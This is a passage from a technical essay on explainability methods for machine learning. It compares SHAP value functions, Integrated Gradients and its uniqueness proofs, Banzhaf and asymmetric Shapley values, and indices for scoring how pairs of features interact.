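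Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but the conditional method gave credit to all ten. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores. Treating patients with similar values as matches helped, but the scores then changed with the definition of similar. Other researchers assume a bell-shaped distribution or train a second model to fill in the missing values. According to Chen, Covert and colleagues, these estimates are generally biased, and the bias is hard to measure because nobody knows the true conditional averages outside very simple cases.

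### The causal argument

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but calculated it with interventional ones, as an approximation that assumes independent features. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that they were improving the wrong thing, because the approximation had been the right definition all along. Their argument has four steps:

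1. The question is how much each input is responsible for the model's output.
2. The inputs to a program cause its output, whatever causes what in the world outside.
3. To measure the effect of a cause, one must set it by hand. Merely observing its value is not enough, because the value may be correlated with other causes. Judea Pearl's theory of causation writes setting a variable by hand as "do".
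4. Setting some inputs by hand leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution, so E[output | do(x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)], which is the interventional value function.

The argument is persuasive if one accepts the first step. It does not require knowing how age, income and debt affect one another, because it concerns only the program. But it does not address what someone can infer about the prediction from an applicant's income. It also does not solve the problem of impossible inputs. The causal claim is true even for an impossible applicant, because the program still returns an output, but it may describe behaviour that no real applicant will encounter.

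Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence from linear models. They defined each feature's true attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, and found that the interventional method came closer to it. This evidence adds little, because they had defined the true attribution as exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model.

Some users do care about causes outside the program. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a fourth value function, in which "do" means changing the real feature and letting the change affect other features. Suppose a person's income fully determines their spending. If the model uses only spending, the interventional version gives income no credit, while the causal version gives it half, because changing income would change spending. If the model uses only income, the conditional version gives spending half the credit, although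 changing spending would not change income, while the causal version gives spending none. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) calls the conditional version's fault causal reversion.

According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), the causal version keeps all four Shapley axioms, so we can't use the axioms to choose between it and the other versions. Asymmetric Shapley values, by contrast, bring in causal knowledge by giving up symmetry. The causal version's main practical drawback is that it requires a causal graph of the features, which analysts rarely have.

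### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that whether interventional or conditional attributions are better depends on the application. They described interventional attributions as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data", and tested the idea on one example of each kind.

The first example was a model of loan defaults trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, the team ranked the features by attribution and then set them to their averages one at a time, up to ten. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was nearly inevitable because the model was linear in the log-odds of default, so setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional attribution. The test assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting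 the others, which is often false for income and debt.

The second example used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia. The team simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did, because they spread credit to the genes that the model had ignored. This is better evidence, since the team knew independently of either method which genes determined the response. But interventional attributions did about as well when the team switched to a model that spreads weight across correlated genes. This approach took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. A scientist looking for these genes could therefore change either the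 value function or the model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues also claim that being true to the model is best for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) argues that this claim reveals an unstated preference for studying models in isolation, which doesn't help in judging how they affect real populations.

### Attempts to choose since 2025

Researchers have not agreed on which version to use. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* reported that the interventional view had become dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described the conditional version as standard. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, notes that popular software now defaults to the interventional version, and argues that the two versions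 estimate different quantities and that neither is better for every purpose. Gnasso develops confidence intervals for a conditional measure of a feature's importance across a whole population. In simulations with 500 data points, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91–96% of the time. An analyst must still decide whether the conditional quantity is the right one to estimate, because the intervals show only how precise the estimate is.

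Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, argues that both kinds of replacement can mislead. A language model classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative, and both methods often misplaced "plot" and "but" when ranking the words. One reason is that the replacement word itself affects the prediction. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" 51%. Lu proposes using replacements that carry no information about the label. This is a reasonable definition of absence, but it is only one of several. The ranking that Lu treats as correct also came from applying quantitative tests to rankings that researchers suggested.

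Such tests often have to delete features too, so they already depend on a definition of absence and cannot provide a neutral way to choose one. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that, even for a linear model, the attribution method that does best in a deletion test changes when deleted features are replaced with random noise instead of zeros.

Another approach is to choose the definition that helps people most. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight definitions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None reliably made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. Drawing each absent feature separately from its own distribution raised the odds that a reviewer would call an explanation clear by about 50%, while a baseline of zeros lowered them by about 40%. Conditional explanations raised the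 odds of greater confidence by 58% without improving accuracy. Several of the researchers work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai. They used a fast approximation that was less reliable for the conditional version, where it agreed with a slower calculation on the top feature only 63% of the time. The study may therefore understate how well exact conditional values would perform, but it gives no reason to expect that comparing usefulness will identify a best definition.

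### Does naming the question settle the choice?

Many of these researchers now say that the value function should be chosen to fit the user's question. Sarpong and Commey, who made the same point about baselines, propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple model of the atmosphere, in which changing the baseline changes how important the variables appear.

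A precise question rules out some definitions of absence. An applicant who asks what the program would return if she entered a different income and changed nothing else is asking about the program's inputs, so a conditional score could mislead her by crediting a feature the program never reads. A regulator who asks whether the predictions carry information about ethnicity can't rely on interventional scores, which are zero for any feature the program doesn't read.

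Even after the user has named the question, several choices remain. The regulator must decide which features to list, which can change a score from 1/2 to 1/6, as in the example of the copied feature. The applicant must choose a comparison group, and her score may depend on what the model does with applicants who could not exist. Both must also decide which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) studies models that convert a weighted sum of features into a probability. When two independent features both equal their averages, each gets zero if the output is the weighted sum, but both can get positive scores if it is the probability, because the conversion is nonlinear.

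Someone also has to state which question an explanation answers. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that ordinary users can't be expected to know what a SHAP score means, and that the provider should state which conclusions it supports. This would prevent some misreadings. But in a dispute over a loan, the provider is the lender, who may prefer to explain which inputs the model uses, while a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know how its predictions relate to ethnicity. Both questions are legitimate, and the Shapley axioms don't favor either, since they hold for the game that answers each one.

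## Integrated Gradients and the axioms for continuous inputs

The Shapley value treats each feature as either present or absent. Many features, such as a pixel's brightness, can also take any value in between, and a neural network's gradient shows how the output responds at each one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses axioms to reject several methods for explaining neural networks and to design a replacement, Integrated Gradients.

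### Methods that the axioms ruled out

The sensitivity axiom applies when the explained input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model's predictions for them differ. That feature must then get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this axiom. Consider a network with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here ReLU(z), a standard component of neural networks, is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the plain gradient and Gradient × Input both give the feature zero.

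The gradient's score of zero correctly describes the effect of a small change to x at 2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness contradicts a local version of the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that has no effect near the explained input. In this example, the local axiom requires 0 and completeness requires 1, so no single score can satisfy both. Violating Sensitivity is therefore a flaw in the gradient only if the explanation is supposed to compare the input with a baseline.

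DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid the flat region by working with whole differences from a baseline. But they break implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g always return the same output, because their inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks return 0. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT works backwards from the output. In f, the value entering the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves each contribution. The contributions are +3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the value entering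 the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, as the output does, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions unchanged and attributes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

A layer-by-layer version of SHAP has the same problem. Lundberg and Lee proposed applying the Shapley value to each layer in turn to save computation on deep networks. Sundararajan and Najmi test this on the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the last multiplication splits the credit equally between x₃ and the product x₁x₂, and the product's half is then split between x₁ and x₂. So x₁, x₂ and x₃ get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃), they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Applying the Shapley value to the whole function gives each feature 1/3, so the layered version also breaks symmetry.

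Sundararajan and colleagues defend implementation invariance by arguing that training can produce either of two equivalent networks by chance, so an attribution shouldn't depend on which one it produced. This argument is persuasive when an applicant wants to know why the model refused her, but less so when an engineer wants to know how this particular network computes its answer.

### How Integrated Gradients works

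Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the explained input x, averages each feature's gradient along the line, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, as completeness requires.

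Completeness follows from ordinary calculus:

1. Let h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line. Then h(0) = f(x′) and h(1) = f(x).
2. By the chain rule, h′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with each gradient taken at that point on the line.
3. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

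The proof needs the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line. This condition still holds if the line crosses kinks at isolated points, but it can fail if the line runs along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the gradient exists nowhere and Integrated Gradients is therefore undefined.

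In practice, a program adds up gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they recommend checking that the attributions sum to the difference in predictions. The method can't explain tree ensembles, which have no useful gradients. It also gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets zero, even if the network recognised a blackbird by its colour. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) mention averaging the results for a black baseline and a white one as a remedy.

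The 2017 paper also used the method to find faults in networks. In a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a biological target, several atoms got identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to a design flaw that kept the network from fully combining information about atoms with information about their bonds. Another network, which classified questions, treated the word "charles" as a cue for a yes/no question. These cases show the method can be useful, but they are weak evidence for the axioms, because a method that violates the axioms might have revealed the same faults.

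### Two ways of dividing a cube and a minimum

Integrated Gradients is closely related to the single-baseline Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi show the connection by dividing each feature's change into m equal steps and treating each step as a separate player. With m = 1, this is the ordinary Shapley value, in which each feature jumps from its baseline value to its final value. As m grows, most random orders of the steps move all the features forward at nearly the same rate, so the path approaches a straight line from the baseline to the input. For a smooth model, the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

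Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give different scores for f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (5, 1). The output rises from 0 to 216. Both features always have the same gradient, 3(x₁ + x₂)², which averages 36 along the line from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x₁ a score of 5 × 36 = 180 and x₂ a score of 36. For the Shapley value, changing x₁ from 0 to 5 adds 125 if x₁ changes first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it changes second, which averages 170. Changing x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 or 91, which averages 46.

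Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity and symmetry, and neither depends on the units of the features. But only Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features. Here the ratio should be 5 to 1, but the Shapley value gives 170 to 46, or about 3.7 to 1.

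Proportionality is appealing when the features are amounts of the same thing. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are an applicant's debts on two credit cards and the model uses only the total, so every dollar has the same effect. If the applicant splits the debt of 5 across two cards, with 2 on one and 3 on the other, the Shapley value of the debt of 1 falls from 46 to 40, although the total is unchanged. Integrated Gradients still gives it 36. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom makes more obvious sense for investors sharing a return than for features of a model. Age and income, for example, rarely enter a model as a sum. But together with the other axioms, proportionality also determines the attributions for models whose features play different roles.

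The Shapley value instead satisfies demand monotonicity, a requirement from the single-baseline uniqueness theorem. If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must never lower its attribution. Integrated Gradients can break this requirement when a model outputs the minimum of two numbers. Suppose a lender calculates one credit limit from income, x₁, and another from collateral, x₂, and offers the smaller one. The baseline is again (0, 0).

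| Explained input | Offer | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (5, 1) | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

At (5, 1), the collateral limit is smaller all along the line, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Neither limit raises the offer while the other is zero, so the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and Najmi mistakenly print 2.5 and −1.5 for the Shapley value. Those numbers would be correct only if an absent limit dropped out of the minimum instead of becoming zero, which would be a different value function.

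Raising the income limit from 0.5 to 5 doubles the offer, but the Integrated Gradients attribution to income falls from 0.5 to 0. When the two limits are equal, the method gives no answer because the line runs along a kink. However, Integrated Gradients correctly identifies the limit that is holding the offer down. Sundararajan and colleagues write of a similar minimum that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

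### Gaps in the uniqueness proofs

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in their 2017 paper that Integrated Gradients is the only suitable method. They defined path methods, which add up gradients along a chosen path from the baseline to the input. For the product x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), for example, a path that raises x₁ before x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, while the straight line gives 1/2 to each. They first claimed, citing a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, that only path methods satisfy completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity and implementation invariance. They then claimed that only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths could satisfy all these axioms too. The Shapley value is one such average. Even the original claim therefore covered only methods that use a single path.

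Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. The theorem is about people sharing the cost of a project, where greater demands never reduce the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must sometimes be negative. But allowing negative attributions also allows paths that raise a feature and then lower it again. For the product x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (1, 0), one such path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The first leg leaves the output at 0, the second raises it by 1 as x₁ rises, and the third lowers it by 1 as x₂ falls. The attributions are 1 and −1, although x₂ has the same value in the baseline and the input. A method that uses this path satisfies all four axioms, but no average of paths that move each feature in only one direction could produce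 these scores.

The same gap affects Sundararajan and Najmi's later proofs, including the one for the single-baseline Shapley value. Those proofs assume that any method satisfying linearity and invariance to units can be reduced to two cost-sharing problems with non-negative shares. Lundstrom and colleagues give a one-feature counterexample, a rule that gives the feature the change in output with its sign reversed. This rule satisfies both properties, but the feature's share is negative whenever the output rises.

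In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) found a gap in the other step of the 2017 argument. Symmetry restricts a method only when two interchangeable features are equal in the input and also equal in the baseline. With two features, a method could take the straight line in those cases and raise x₁ before x₂ in all others. It would satisfy symmetry but give scores of 125 and 91 in the cube example. The gap arose because the original proof covered only a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line, which remains the simplest path.

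### Repairing the proofs with more axioms

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first step with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as features move from their baseline to their final values. This rules out the detour through (0, 1). For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity are exactly those that average attributions along paths that never reverse direction. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along kinks.

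That still leaves infinitely many methods, including the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore prove four uniqueness theorems for Integrated Gradients, each using a different requirement to rule out the other methods.

| Distinguishing requirement | What it means | How the Shapley value breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | Scores come from one path, not an average of several | It averages one path for each order of the features |
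| Proportionality | If only the sum of the features matters, scores are proportional to their values | It divides the cube 170 to 46, not 5 to 1 |
| Symmetric monotonicity | A feature with at least as steep an effect gets at least as high a score per unit of change | In the cube, the effects are equally steep, but the scores per unit are 34 and 46 |
| Division by powers | In a product of powers, scores are proportional to the exponents | For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), it gives equal shares, not 100/101 and 1/101 |

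The single-path theorem also requires symmetry and invariance to units. Symmetry forces the path to the input (1, 1) to be straight. Invariance to units closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found by extending this result to inputs such as (5, 1). A change of units can turn (5, 1) into (1, 1), so the path to (5, 1) must be a stretched copy of the path to (1, 1), which makes it straight too. The theorem based on powers requires a continuity condition instead, so that attributions for polynomials determine those for other smooth functions.

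These theorems are sound, but they are unlikely to persuade someone who prefers the Shapley value. Anyone who thinks the two credit limits deserve equal credit can reject the requirement that rules this out. The single-path requirement is especially weak as a principle because it concerns how to calculate the scores, not what they should be like. Its main justification is that it saves computation. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, the Shapley value needs 10,000 runs of the model to evaluate just one order of the 10,000 features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best method exists, and suggest using the distinguishing requirements to recognise when Integrated Gradients is suitable.

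Researchers also choose other paths for practical reasons, such as using curved ones to reduce noise in the attributions. Sarpong and Commey list the path among the modelling choices that a study should report. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a path adapted to the model and argues that it satisfies symmetry for the networks the paper covers. The paper also repeats the 2017 claim that only the straight line satisfies symmetry for every function, although Lerma and Lucas had published their counterexample four years earlier.

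### Do the axioms lead back to Gradient × Input?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that the usual axioms keep every method close to Gradient × Input on nearly linear models. The continuity condition in their theorem, called Lipschitz continuity, means that if two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, their attributions differ by at most Lε, for some fixed number L. The proof has three steps:

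1. Write the model as a linear approximation plus a remainder. By linearity, the attributions of the model are the sum of the attributions of the two parts.
2. Each term of the linear approximation depends on one feature, so completeness and the dummy axiom determine its attribution. Feature i gets its gradient times xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is Gradient × Input when the baseline is zero.
3. The remainder is small if the model is nearly linear, so by continuity its attributions are small too. With d features between 0 and 1, they are at most L × d × M / 2, where M measures the model's greatest curvature.

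For a linear model, M is zero and all such methods agree exactly. This is reasonable, because multiplying each coefficient by the feature's change is the natural way to explain a linear model. Gradient × Input has a bad reputation because of its behaviour on deep networks, where it can highlight the edges in an image whatever the network has learned. The theorem constrains attributions only weakly there. Even for the product x₁x₂, where d = 2 and M = 1, it permits a difference of up to L, and completeness requires L to be at least √2, or about 1.41. The attributions may therefore differ from Gradient × Input by more than the entire output at (1, 1), which is 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing is reduced, and so does the permitted difference. The earlier experiments they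 cite, in which common methods behaved like Gradient × Input on deep ReLU networks, are better evidence for their concern.

The continuity condition also excludes Integrated Gradients. Consider the model f(x₁, x₂) = 0.01 × sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)), whose output never exceeds 0.01 in size. The two features are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so their gradients there are always 100 and −100. Integrated Gradients therefore gives them scores of 100 and −100, although the model is almost indistinguishable from one that always returns zero. The theorem's conclusion still holds for Integrated Gradients, but it has to be shown separately, using the fact that the gradient of a nearly linear model barely changes along the line.

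### Building attributions from boxes

Taimeskhanov and Garreau build their attributions from simple models called indicator functions, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features between 0 and 1, a box is a rectangle in which x₁ lies between a and b and x₂ lies between c and d. One of their suggestions gives x₁ a score of d − c if it lies within its interval and 0 otherwise. Similarly, x₂ gets a score of b − a if it lies within its interval and 0 otherwise. If the interval from c to d is wide, x₂ would probably have fallen inside it anyway, so x₁ deserves more of the credit.

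A grid of small boxes, each with its own height, can approximate any continuous model. By linearity, the model's attributions are approximately the sum of the boxes' attributions, weighted by height. As the boxes shrink, the attribution of x₁ becomes the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies uniformly from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this average partial dependence.

The starting choice looks reasonable for a single box but can give odd results for a whole model. Suppose the model returns x₂, and x₂ = 0.2. Then x₂ scores 0.2, while x₁, which the model doesn't use, scores 0.5, the average of x₂. It therefore ranks above the only feature that matters. Subtracting the overall average of 0.5 from each score would give more sensible scores of 0 for x₁ and −0.3 for x₂. The framework also permits this, because it amounts to choosing different scores for the boxes.

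The framework permits a wide range of methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that every method satisfying linearity and a continuity condition is a weighted sum or integral of the model's outputs, so choosing a method means choosing the weights for each feature and input. Some weights give the conditional value function with one feature present and others give the interventional one, so the dispute over how to treat absent features becomes a dispute over which weights to choose. The single-baseline Shapley value also fits the framework, since it adds and subtracts the model's outputs on mixtures of the input and the baseline. Integrated Gradients does not fit because it violates the continuity condition, as the sine example shows.

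Taimeskhanov and Garreau also suggest choosing the weights that perform best on a test. They find the best weights for recall, which they define as the share of a linear model's important features whose scores pass a threshold. But recall doesn't penalise high scores for unimportant features, so weights that give every feature the same high score can achieve perfect recall. A stricter test would exclude those weights, but someone would have to choose it, and even recall requires knowing which features are important.

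## Rival values from changed axioms

Researchers who object to one of Shapley's axioms can drop or replace it, which often yields another value with its own uniqueness theorem. To compare these values, suppose a model with three features returns 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. If the features are added one at a time, only the last one changes the output. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so it gives each feature 1/3. Completeness and symmetry alone force this answer, so a value that gives a different one must violate at least one of those two axioms.

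### Giving up completeness

The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power, averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, weighting every coalition equally. In the three-feature game, each feature can join four coalitions: the empty one, either of the other features alone, or both. It adds 1 only when it joins both, so each feature gets 1/4 and the scores sum to 3/4 instead of 1.

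The gap between the sum of the scores and the prediction depends on the game. If the output is 1 only when all ten features are present, each feature gets 1/512 and the scores sum to about 0.02. If any two of three features are enough to produce 1, each gets 1/2 and the scores sum to 1.5. Rescaling the scores to sum to the prediction would give a rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom but differs from the Shapley value, so by Shapley's theorem it must violate additivity.

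The Banzhaf value satisfies an axiom called 2-efficiency instead of completeness. Under 2-efficiency, if an analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature must get the sum of their separate scores. Suppose features 2 and 3 are an applicant's salary and bonus, and the lender replaces them with a single feature for income. The Banzhaf value gives income 1/2, which is the sum of the 1/4 it gave salary and the 1/4 it gave bonus. The Shapley value also gives income 1/2, but it gave salary and bonus a total of 2/3. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom single out either the Shapley value or the Banzhaf value, depending on which notion of efficiency one adds.

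### Giving up symmetry

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object to symmetry when one feature causes another. If one feature completely determines another, both carry the same information about the prediction, and under the conditional value function symmetry forces them to share the credit equally. An analyst might prefer to give the cause all of it. Asymmetric Shapley values allow this by averaging over only some of the orders in which features arrive, or by giving some orders more weight. One option, which Frye and colleagues call distal, uses only the orders in which known causes arrive before their effects.

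In the three-feature game, the order 1, 2, 3 gives scores of 0, 0 and 1. Partial causal knowledge gives other answers:

| What the analyst knows | Orders allowed | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 causes 2 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 causes both 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 causes 2, which causes 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Feature 2's value goes from 1/3 to 2/3 and then to 0 as the analyst learns more, although the game never changes. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. The sensitivity matters in practice because the user supplies the knowledge. The R and Python package *shapr* (2025) requires the user to specify the causal order, in full or in part.

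The table also shows that putting causes first does not always give them more credit. Feature 1, the root cause, gets none because all three features are necessary and the last to arrive completes the set. If any one feature were sufficient, the first to arrive would get all the credit. Frye and colleagues had in mind the second kind of case, in which features duplicate one another's information.

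Their main example is closer to that case. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. It accounted for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. The model was right 85% of the time, compared with 76% for always guessing the more common class. Someone who wants to know whether sex influences predictions through other features would learn more from the asymmetric score.

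These weighted averages are not the only values that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, though Frye and colleagues state that they are. Another rule takes twice the scores from the order 1, 2, 3 and subtracts the scores from the order 3, 2, 1. The result is −1, 0 and 2, which sums to 1, and the rule satisfies all three axioms in every game. Excluding this rule requires another condition, for example that no feature gets a negative score when adding features never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues had to add a similar condition to the theory of path methods.

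### The error in the SHAP theorem

The fixed-order rule also shows why Lundberg and Lee were wrong to treat symmetry as redundant in the theorem behind SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample in the model x₁x₂x₃, with every feature equal to 1, which is essentially the three-feature game. Adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives 0, 0 and 1 instead of 1/3 each, yet the rule has all three properties that the theorem requires:

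- It satisfies local accuracy because the marginal contributions along any order sum to the total.
- It satisfies missingness because an absent feature adds nothing when its turn comes.
- It satisfies consistency because each score is a single marginal contribution, which cannot fall if the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition.

Adding symmetry, as Young did in 1985, repairs the theorem. KernelSHAP is unaffected, since it still estimates the Shapley value. But the error undermines Lundberg and Lee's argument that DeepLIFT must break consistency. Under the corrected theorem, DeepLIFT could break symmetry instead, so showing that it is inconsistent requires a concrete example.

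### Scores for pairs of features

One score per feature cannot show which features work together. In a film review, "not" may matter only because it reverses "good". *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) therefore scores pairs of features as well as single ones. The paper applies the method to a network that rates the sentiment of reviews. For a review saying that fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", an interaction that captured the negation equalled 78% of the total change in the network's output.

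The joint effect of features i and j, when the features in T are already present, is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is positive if the two features add more together than they do separately. An index for pairs must average these effects over different sets T, and the four Shapley axioms no longer determine how. In the three-feature game, symmetry requires every feature to get the same score a and every pair to get the same score b. Completeness, which now covers both kinds of score, requires 3a + 3b = 1. The dummy axiom does not apply because no feature is a dummy. Infinitely many values of a and b satisfy this equation, so researchers have added other requirements.

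| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum | Required besides linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | Features get Shapley values, which determine the pair scores |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Completeness and interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | Completeness and best fit |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2-efficiency and best fit |

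The Shapley interaction index is the oldest of the four. It scores a pair by how much one feature's Shapley value rises when the other goes from always absent to always present. In the three-feature game, that value rises from 0 to 1/2, so each pair scores 1/2. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the index breaks completeness and so exaggerates interactions. In this game, the pair scores alone sum to 3/2, although the model's output is 1.

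Their replacement restores completeness and adds the interaction distribution axiom. If a game's value is nonzero only when every member of some group is present, no smaller set inside that group may get any credit, unless it has the largest size that the explanation covers. The axiom is meant to keep joint effects out of the scores for single features. Suppose the value is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. If the explanation stops at pairs, each feature must get 0, and the three pairs share the 1 equally. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the pair scores then mix pair effects with the effects of larger groups. Including triples would solve this here, because the triple would get the whole 1, but it would lengthen the explanation.

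Tsai and colleagues find this axiom less natural than Shapley's own. They start instead from the fact that Shapley values are the best-fitting scores in the weighted regression that KernelSHAP runs. Faith-Shap adds pair scores to this regression. The sum of the scores for the features and pairs inside each coalition should be as close as possible to the coalition's value, and must equal it exactly for the empty and full coalitions. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one set of regression weights is compatible with the four axioms.

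In the three-feature game, those weights are equal for coalitions of one and two features, so the calculation is short:

1. A coalition of one feature earns 0, and the scores predict a.
2. A coalition of two earns 0, and the scores predict 2a + b.
3. The full coalition requires a + b = 1/3, so the prediction for two features is a + 1/3.
4. There are three coalitions of each size, so the regression minimises 3a² + 3(a + 1/3)². The minimum is at a = −1/6, which gives b = 1/2.

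The squared errors sum to 1/6, compared with 1/3 for the Shapley–Taylor scores. However, the better fit gives each feature a negative score, even though no feature ever lowers the output.

Each team supports its index with an example that favors it. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + cx₁x₂x₃, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. They expect each feature to get 1 and the three pairs to share c, and the Shapley–Taylor index gives these values. By linearity, Faith-Shap gives each feature 1 − c/6. If c is 12, each feature gets −1, even though adding a feature always raises the output by at least 1.

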